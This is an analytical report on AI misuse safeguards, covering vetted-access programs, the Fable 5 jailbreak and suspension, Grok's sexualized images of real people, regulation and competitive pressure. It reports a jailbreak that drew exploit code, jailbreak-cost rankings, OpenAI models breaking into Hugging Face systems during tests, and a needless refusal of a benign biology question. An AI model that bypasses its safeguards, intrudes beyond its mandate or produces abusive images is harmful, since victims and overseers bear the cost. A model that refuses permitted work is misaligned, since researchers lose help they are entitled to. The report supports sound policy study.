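Anthropic first gave a small group of mostly large organizations access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April 2026 that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, and each organization first had to meet its security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members included power, water and health care companies, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

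A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic merged the two programs in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, but the merged program offers three levels of access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes who can apply for each.

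| Tier | Who qualifies | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, malware analysis |
| Red Team | Organizations only | The above, plus authorized attacks on systems to test their defenses |
| Specialized | A small group authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | The fewest restrictions |

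Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, while Red Team applications take a few weeks (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). For the Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members will join, Anthropic vets each organization together with the US government. Some blocks remain after approval; for example, a Red Team customer still cannot use Claude to deploy ransomware.

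When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could join by passing an automated identity check, and businesses could request access for a whole team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a later expansion that gave customers in the highest tiers a more permissive model. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits verified users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

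The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of participating defenders across the 2,000 organizations and workspaces, but does not include how long approval takes.

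That is about ten times the roughly 200 organizations in Glasswing after its June expansion, but the totals aren't directly comparable. Glasswing members got Anthropic's most capable model, while many Daybreak participants may have only Blue. The Glasswing total also excludes security teams in the original Cyber Verification Program.

### Access for biologists

Biology programs have developed more slowly. Even after its August update, Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology research. On August 27, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled in an access program the company was setting up with the US government, but did not give their number. Other biologists and chemists could use only Opus models for such work, even if they received free subscriptions under the science program announced the same day.

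The result was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. It was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply.

OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. It says it considers an institution's governance, biosafety and security before granting access to a less restricted service. On the program's page, OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

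A biologist who doesn't want to apply for verified access can try an open-weight model instead. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a clinical sample so that laboratories can study the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and a molecular biologist scored the other models' answers.

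| Model | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 85% | $0.99 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum effort | 85% | $0.05 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 | 7.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | about $0.025 | – |

The scores come from one question and one judge, so they are weak evidence of which model is best at biology. But they show that someone deciding whether to apply for verified access has an alternative. Spending hours on an application makes no sense for one question that DeepSeek can answer for five cents, though it may be worthwhile for a laboratory that needs the most capable model every day.

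### What participants have found

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, Claims Journal reports. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had been rated high or critical severity.

The partners' figure comes from reports by just 33 organizations, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That is plausible if the other members found flaws at a similar rate, but organizations with impressive results may have been more likely to report them.

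Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Blanco cites a calculation by The Register, a technology news site, that only 516 of 5,674 confirmed flaws (9%) appeared as patched. Anthropic says this understates the number of fixes, because fewer than half of its partners reported them. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck followed 225 vulnerabilities linked to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited fewer than 0.5% of them, or at most one. Either most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, or defenders fixed them in time.

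Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced on-site engineers for critical infrastructure and free scans for open-source projects. Access to a better model may not help a water utility that has nobody to install security fixes.

None of these results measures recovered sales. The share of lost revenue that a program recovers depends on how many blocked customers apply, how many pass and how many still buy. If 60% apply, 80% of those pass and 90% of those still buy, the program recovers 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 43%, of the lost revenue, assuming the customers spend similar amounts.

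Free access makes uptake an even weaker guide to revenue. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and its other early participants. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders with limited resources, and wants them to use it within six months. Some of these customers may start paying when the subsidies end, but others, such as rural water utilities, may never be profitable to serve.

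### The cost of checking customers

Vetting takes skilled staff. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends five hours on an application, each review costs $500. A company that spends $10,000 a month on AI will soon cover that, but an independent researcher who spends $100 a month would take at least five months. At 10,000 applications a year, the work would occupy about 28 full-time reviewers. An automated identity check is far cheaper, but it doesn't establish what the applicant intends to do.

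Vetting also burdens customers, who have to document their work, secure their systems and usually accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept more surveillance in return for Claude without its filters. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers Mythos 5.2, although eligible security customers who already have zero data retention (ZDR) can keep it for now. OpenAI also warned that it may limit ZDR for its more permissive models, especially when customers use them through another company's platform.

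The wait for approval can also be a problem. A few weeks' delay may not matter to a company planning next year's security tests, but a hospital with ransomware on its network needs help the same day. Organizations like the hospital would have to get approval before an emergency.

A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, because it comes with looser safeguards and a legitimate customer's reputation. If 10,000 people have verified access and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, thieves would take about ten a year. The company therefore has to keep monitoring customers after it approves them.

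Both companies also let customers benefit from a restricted model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a tool that uses Mythos to scan a customer's own code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In June, OpenAI began allowing vetted security vendors to build its trusted-access models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 such products and services.

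This approach reaches organizations that would never apply for direct access, and one check on a vendor can serve thousands of its customers. But it mainly suits well-defined tasks. A drug researcher who needs to discuss an unexpected result cannot easily do so through a tool that only returns a patch or an alert. Even in security, a thief who broke into a customer's account could read a list of unfixed flaws in that customer's software.

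### Who gets left out

Anthropic and OpenAI have published how many organizations are in Glasswing and Daybreak, but not how many are in their biology programs, and neither company reports how many applicants it rejects. The programs' rules still give some idea of who will struggle to get in. Anthropic's Defense tier accepts small security firms and individual researchers, but an individual needs a record of reported vulnerabilities, which a talented student may not have. The Red Team tier excludes individuals, so a freelance penetration tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission, cannot apply alone. OpenAI's biology program similarly favors institutions over scientists working independently or at new companies.

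Foreign customers face an additional risk because the US government has a say in some of the programs. After the June export-control order took Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic first restored it to US organizations that the government had approved on June 26. DIGIT reported that the company was still working with officials to extend access to other American and international partners. A European power company could therefore pass Anthropic's checks and still lose access to the model because of a US government decision. That risk may discourage it from building its security work around Mythos.

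### Should AI companies decide who counts as legitimate?

The blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) broadly supports vetting but objects that it makes Anthropic the arbiter of responsible security research. The company writes the rules, judges the applications and can see much of what successful applicants do. If the most capable models become essential for research, rejection could put a scientist or security firm at a serious disadvantage.

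Anthropic also has commercial interests in biology, one of the fields it polices. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company has set up its own biology laboratory and is expanding a drug program. A drug company that applies for verified access may therefore have to describe its research to a future competitor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has favored its own projects or misused an application, but some companies may not want to take that risk.

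OpenAI argues that objective criteria such as identity checks allow broad access without arbitrary decisions about who deserves it, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI adds that advanced capabilities will probably not stay within a few American companies for long, so getting defensive tools to trusted users is urgent.

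Identity checks limit favoritism at the lowest level of access, where the same rule can apply to everyone. They offer less protection at higher levels. OpenAI still chooses which institutions may join its biology program, and somebody has to judge whether each institution's safety controls are good enough.

Anthropic justifies its tiers by the danger of dual-use work. Without vetting, it would have to block legitimate specialists along with attackers or give both the same capabilities. The US government's role in the Specialized tier means Anthropic does not decide alone, but this will not reassure foreign applicants or Americans who distrust the government. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best organization to run large cybersecurity projects. If such a body also handled vetting, applicants would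 not have to reveal their plans to a company that might compete with them, and several AI providers could accept the same approval.

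## What does it cost to have safeguards that are too weak?

A company with weak safeguards can suddenly lose its best product, but penalties bear little relation to the harm done. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a US government order over one reported bypass of its safeguards. xAI's chatbot Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days around the start of 2026, and the EU had still not decided that case in December.

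### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers soon found a way to prompt it that bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells competing models. Roytburg cites some media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House and others that it told Anthropic first.

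On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national security export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

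Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans if it had had better identity checks. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such checks would add a burden at sign-up even for people who never ask anything dangerous.

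The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only tasks that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

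Many security specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized a letter, signed by dozens of executives, that described the capability as normal for any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, said the usual response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, blamed Anthropic, saying it had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and calling the issue "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also mentions reports of suspected distillation by Chinese laboratories. If those suspicions influenced the order, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for it.

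Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5, but they don't show what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique and more time. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence of something worse.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. But Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, all the leading developers would have to stop releasing new models. The company still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out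 in law.

### The price of getting Fable 5 back

To restore access, Anthropic worked with the government on the stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic did not publish a rate for these extra false positives.

Blocked requests fell back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker could therefore have got much the same help from the older model, unless its safeguards also stopped the request. The classifier probably benefited Anthropic mainly by allowing the company to sell Fable 5 again. Programmers faced more interruptions as a result, although a wider safety margin might also have stopped some more serious attacks.

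Anthropic made other commitments that could take time. It promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. If testers find a problem, Anthropic may have to delay the launch. The company also opened a program for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and began working with other companies to draft a shared scale for rating jailbreaks.

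### How much revenue did the suspension cost?

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", but Business Standard's report on the prospectus gives no figure for lost sales.

FutureSearch estimated the effect by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. It made the later forecasts on June 18, while Fable 5 was still offline.

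| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of selling shares to the public by May 21, 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
| Low-end estimate of market value 90 days after the share sale | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch's low-end estimate, the value it gave Anthropic a 90% chance of exceeding, fell by $123 billion. That was not an expected loss, and the median estimate rose slightly for reasons unrelated to the order. FutureSearch was mainly worried that Anthropic would have to explain the government's action to investors, which could delay the share sale.

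Most of the damage in these forecasts soon disappeared. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised its low-end estimate to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast during the suspension.

The revenue forecast stayed the same because most of Anthropic's business continued. Claude Code, its fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not affect. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

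Anthropic's second-quarter revenue gives a rough sense of the possible loss. It was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, which comes to $2.4 billion over 19 days. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought in 10% of that, or $240 million. Anthropic would have lost all of it if every customer had stopped buying, and $120 million, about 1% of the quarter's revenue, if they had all used the same number of tokens on an Opus model at half the price. The true loss could be well outside this range because the 10% share is only an assumption.

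Even a loss of that size might not justify much stricter safeguards by itself. If stricter safeguards cost $20 million a year in lost sales and a suspension costs $120 million, the safeguards pay for themselves only if they lower the annual chance of a suspension by at least 17 percentage points (20 ÷ 120). If a longer suspension costs $2 billion, lowering that chance by one percentage point is enough. A company's estimate of the worst case therefore matters more than the average cost of a short interruption.

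### Grok and sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could tag Grok and ask it to edit photographs of real people. Grok produced images of people, including children, undressed or in sexualized positions, and posted them publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, or roughly 190 a minute (Fortune, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

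Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Not all such images are illegal or based on photographs of real people, so the percentage does not measure abuse directly, but it suggests that making sexualized images was a common use of the product.

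xAI had spent little on preventing this. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or about 28 million for each member of a three-person team.

xAI restricted Grok within weeks. In mid-January, it confirmed that Grok would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing" on X, according to Delouya and Gold in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. The change was cheap compared with training a new model, and xAI could have made it before anyone complained.

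In June, an investigation found that Grok's platform still hosted sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The finding does not prove that the January restriction had failed, because hosting an image is different from generating a new one. Removing existing images is also part of the cost of a weak safeguard, and it takes longer than blocking new requests.

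### How regulators responded to Grok

Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect on January 12, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. A national block immediately stops a company from serving its customers there, whereas a fine may come years later or not at all.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation the same day. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but said its investigation would continue. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

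By October, Ofcom had made no findings about Grok. It had discovered a separate weakness that let some unverified accounts see pornography, and X fixed it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content to reach a result sooner, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

The European Commission was also still investigating in December. EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, but X did not mention Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual reports. In one, it called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission disagrees, other platforms could leave their chatbots out of their reports too.

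Politics may affect the result. Vergnolle describes intense US pressure on European regulators to enforce these rules less strictly. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has joined Elon Musk's effort to overturn the Commission's €120 million fine against X for breaking transparency rules. That fine is unrelated to Grok's images.

It is unclear whether Grok lost users or revenue. The estimate of 83.5 million monthly users covers late 2025, so it cannot show whether people left after the scandal. The scandal does not seem to have deterred investors from buying shares in SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. SpaceX went public at a value of $1.77 trillion while the investigations were still open. But most of that value may have come from its other businesses, so the share price is weak evidence about Grok.

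### Lawsuits and insurance

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualized images of her. The company almost immediately countersued, claiming that X's user agreement did not allow her to sue in New York. A person with less money or publicity might drop the case after being countersued.

Four other people have brought a proposed class action against xAI in San José, California, which would combine many victims' claims in one case. Their amended complaint accuses the company of failing to meet industry standards, according to MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026). If a court accepts industry standards as the test, every safeguard that becomes common among developers could raise the legal minimum for the rest.

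On July 30, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to remain anonymous, according to Mealey's *Grok Deepfake Plaintiffs May Proceed Anonymously, Judge Says* (2026). That removes one reason victims might not sue, since giving their names could draw more attention to the images. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's attempt to pause the case and move it to Texas.

A class action could be expensive even if each person receives little. If 100,000 people each received $1,000, xAI would owe $100 million. That would require the court to allow a class that large and the plaintiffs to win or settle. Until then, xAI's only certain costs are its legal fees.

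Insurance can change how strongly such a risk affects a company's decisions. If a developer loses a $500 million case and its insurance covers up to $100 million, it pays the other $400 million itself. If the policy excludes harm caused by AI, the developer pays the full $500 million. Such an exclusion gives the developer more reason to invest in safeguards, and so do lower premiums for careful developers. If premiums are the same for everyone, insurance makes weak safeguards less costly.

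Neither insurance nor liability works well for a catastrophe. Anthropic has warned investors that the damage from one could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion contributed to $1 trillion in damage, its owners would lose at most a tenth of what the victims lost.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

On December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act banned AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced the change.

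The EU ban on "nudification" apps also covers general image tools. A company may not sell an image system in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent nudification, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Selling a system with weak safeguards is therefore illegal in itself, so regulators may be able to act before a victim comes forward. Courts and regulators will still have to decide which measures are reasonable.

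Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to any company with revenue above €500 million. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €700 million. A fine that large would pay for the 40-person safeguards team in the earlier example, which costs about $20 million a year, for decades.

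Small operators have less to fear if regulators cannot find them, because a fine of €35 million means little to an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, though one day is too short to judge the law.

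The Commission is therefore also looking at the companies that help people find these apps. On the first day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how the apps reach users through their services and what they have done to limit this. These companies are easy to identify and have a lot of European revenue to protect.

### Why some developers pay and others don't

A developer's expected penalty depends on more than the harm its product causes. A simple formula is:

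E = d × a × e × L

Here, d is the chance that someone detects the misuse, a is the chance that investigators can trace it to the developer's product, e is the chance that a government or court can enforce a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty. The table applies the formula, with illustrative probabilities, to three developers that would each face a $100 million penalty.

| Product | Detected | Traced | Enforced | Expected penalty |
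|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that posts its images publicly | 90% | 95% | 50% | $43 million |
| Chatbot used in private | 20% | 50% | 50% | $5 million |
| Model that people download and run themselves | 20% | 10% | 10% | $0.2 million |

The Grok scandal was difficult to ignore because Grok posted its images on a social network, where researchers could count them and victims could see which product had made them. But if a private chatbot helps someone write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A company that monitors its own product closely may even increase its legal risk, because it creates records of misuse that a less careful competitor would not have.

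Jurisdiction and the form of the product also matter. British law covers AI images that people share on a social network. According to the law firm Katten, it does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* also reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts its action against standalone chatbots.

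The US government could stop Anthropic within hours because the company is American and runs Fable 5 on servers it controls. A US order to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, would have been much harder to enforce, although that model could find the same vulnerabilities. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Roytburg, warned that such orders could push foreign customers toward AI from their own countries. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

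The contrast with Grok suggests that careful developers are not always safer from punishment. Fable 5 had some of the strictest safeguards of any public model, and the reported bypass led to no known attack, but Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks. X was investigated over millions of images but kept operating during the investigations, apart from local restrictions such as Malaysia's. The agencies had different powers and aims, and the US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use. Even so, a developer comparing the two cases might reasonably conclude that political relations matter as much as safeguards.

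Developers of downloadable models escape most of these costs. Once people have copied a model to their own computers, the developer cannot switch it off, add a new classifier or see their requests, so it has no stored requests that could connect it to an attack. Someone else may also have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. A court would then have to decide whether to blame the original developer, the person who changed the model or the person who used it.

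The law can still reach some of these developers. The EU's ban applies to anyone who puts a covered system on the European market, and a large company that publishes an image model may have enough business there to take a 7% fine seriously. Enforcement is much harder against a small foreign developer or an anonymous person who modifies a model and posts it online. In those cases, regulators may have to rely on the websites, app stores and cloud services that distribute or run the model.

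## Do permissive rivals make developers loosen their safeguards?

Competition gives developers a reason to loosen safeguards, but there is no clear public case of a developer weakening its protection against the most dangerous misuse because a rival was more permissive. The closest case is Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to let some customers use its best models without data storage. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their cybersecurity safeguards, although Google and xAI offered models that testers could reliably jailbreak for less than $300.

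### Why a permissive rival changes the calculation

In an illustrative example, a safeguard annoys customers who together spend $500 million a year with an AI company. If every rival is equally strict, the company loses 2% of that business. If one rival is permissive, it loses 20%. The safeguard prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year. Without it, the company would bear only 10% of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost trust, and other people would bear the rest.

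| | Every rival is strict | One rival is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the company loses | $10 million | $100 million |
| Harm it avoids paying for | $50 million | $50 million |
| Company's gain from the safeguard | $40 million | −$50 million |
| Society's gain | at least $490 million | at least $400 million |

The company keeps the safeguard in the first case and drops it in the second, though society gains from the safeguard in both. The last row counts all the lost revenue as a loss to society, which overstates that loss because the rival earns much of that revenue. The company breaks even when 10% of the business leaves.

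Suppose two such companies face the same choice, and customers who leave a strict one for a permissive one take all their spending with them. The table shows one company's annual gain or loss compared with a market where neither has the safeguard.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | +$40 million | −$50 million |
| Company drops it | +$100 million | $0 |

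Each company earns more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, although each would be $40 million better off if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a related race, in which teams can improve their chances of building a powerful AI first by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger. The race has a single winner, whereas several companies can share the market for chatbots, so those companies may face less pressure to cut safeguards.

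The example also assumes that lost revenue is all lost profit, but a company that loses customers no longer pays for the computing power they used. If it keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit, losing $100 million in sales costs it only $40 million, and the safeguard is worth keeping again.

A 20% loss is plausible only if the permissive rival's model is about as good as the strict company's. In Kireyev and Vitorino's model of the chatbot market, better answers often outweighed more frequent refusals, and shared moderation rules could help proprietary models, much as they help the strict company here.

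Finally, the example assumes that attackers give up when the safeguard stops them. If they switched to the permissive rival and still caused 70% of the harm, the safeguard would prevent only $150 million of it. The company might still avoid the same $50 million in costs, because victims would blame the rival. Developers use the possibility that attackers will switch to justify lowering their safeguards when a rival's are weak.

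### What counts as competitive loosening

Developers can loosen safeguards for many reasons, including customer complaints and political pressure. There is good evidence that competition caused a change if it meets three conditions:

1. The safeguard now gives less protection against harm.
2. The change followed a rival's move, such as the release of a more permissive product.
3. The company's documents or statements link the two.

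The third condition is hard to meet because companies have little reason to admit that a rival made them less careful, so a change that fails it may still have been a response to competition.

The first condition distinguishes loosening a safeguard from improving its precision. Suppose a classifier handles a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the company is considering two replacements for it.

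| Version | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 500 |
| More precise replacement | 95 | 75 |
| Looser replacement | 80 | 75 |

Both replacement classifiers reduce false positives by 85%, so customers with harmless requests would notice the same improvement, but only the second lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic attributed its August biology update to better precision. Outsiders would need to try the same attacks on the old and new classifiers to check such a claim.

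### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI wrote competition into its safety policy in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must meet three conditions:

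- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The argument for it rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, safeguards prevent little harm and still inconvenience honest customers.

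But several small increases in risk can add up. Suppose five developers loosen their safeguards one after another, and each raises the overall risk by 2%, which it considers too little to matter. Together, they raise it by about 10% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104).

A developer could also loosen its safeguards considerably and still meet the requirement to stay ahead of the rival. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared four models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity.

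| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until a jailbreak cost $1,000, attackers would need at least 93% less money, but its model would still cost more than three times as much to break as Gemini and 17 times as much as Grok. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

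These costs apply to fairly unskilled attackers using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The results show only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these particular attacks.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger other companies' models already pose. This part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival influenced the decision.

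OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or dropped. In the breach, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests at OpenAI.

### Similar terms at other companies

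*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Any of these companies might therefore reduce its own safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. But the researchers point out that a company may not know enough about a rival's model to make that comparison reliably. Independent tests such as FAR.AI's could help, although they could also give companies evidence to justify loosening their safeguards.

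The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes the alternative as a standard that stays fixed whatever other companies do. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says fixed standards are clear and consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others are less careful.

One of Fable 5's safeguards depends on what other companies' models can do. After restoring the model in July 2026, Anthropic said it aims to block Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models would struggle to find. It treats vulnerabilities that those models can already find as low-risk, although it still blocks many requests to find them as a safety margin. When a rival releases a better model, some requests can therefore move from dangerous to low-risk without any change in Anthropic's rules.

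Loosening safeguards to match a more permissive rival may be sensible. If attackers can already find a flaw with another model, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly hurts the people trying to fix it. But the argument is weaker if the other model is expensive or hard to get, or if its developer soon repairs a weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic would then need to tighten its rules again to restore the original protection.

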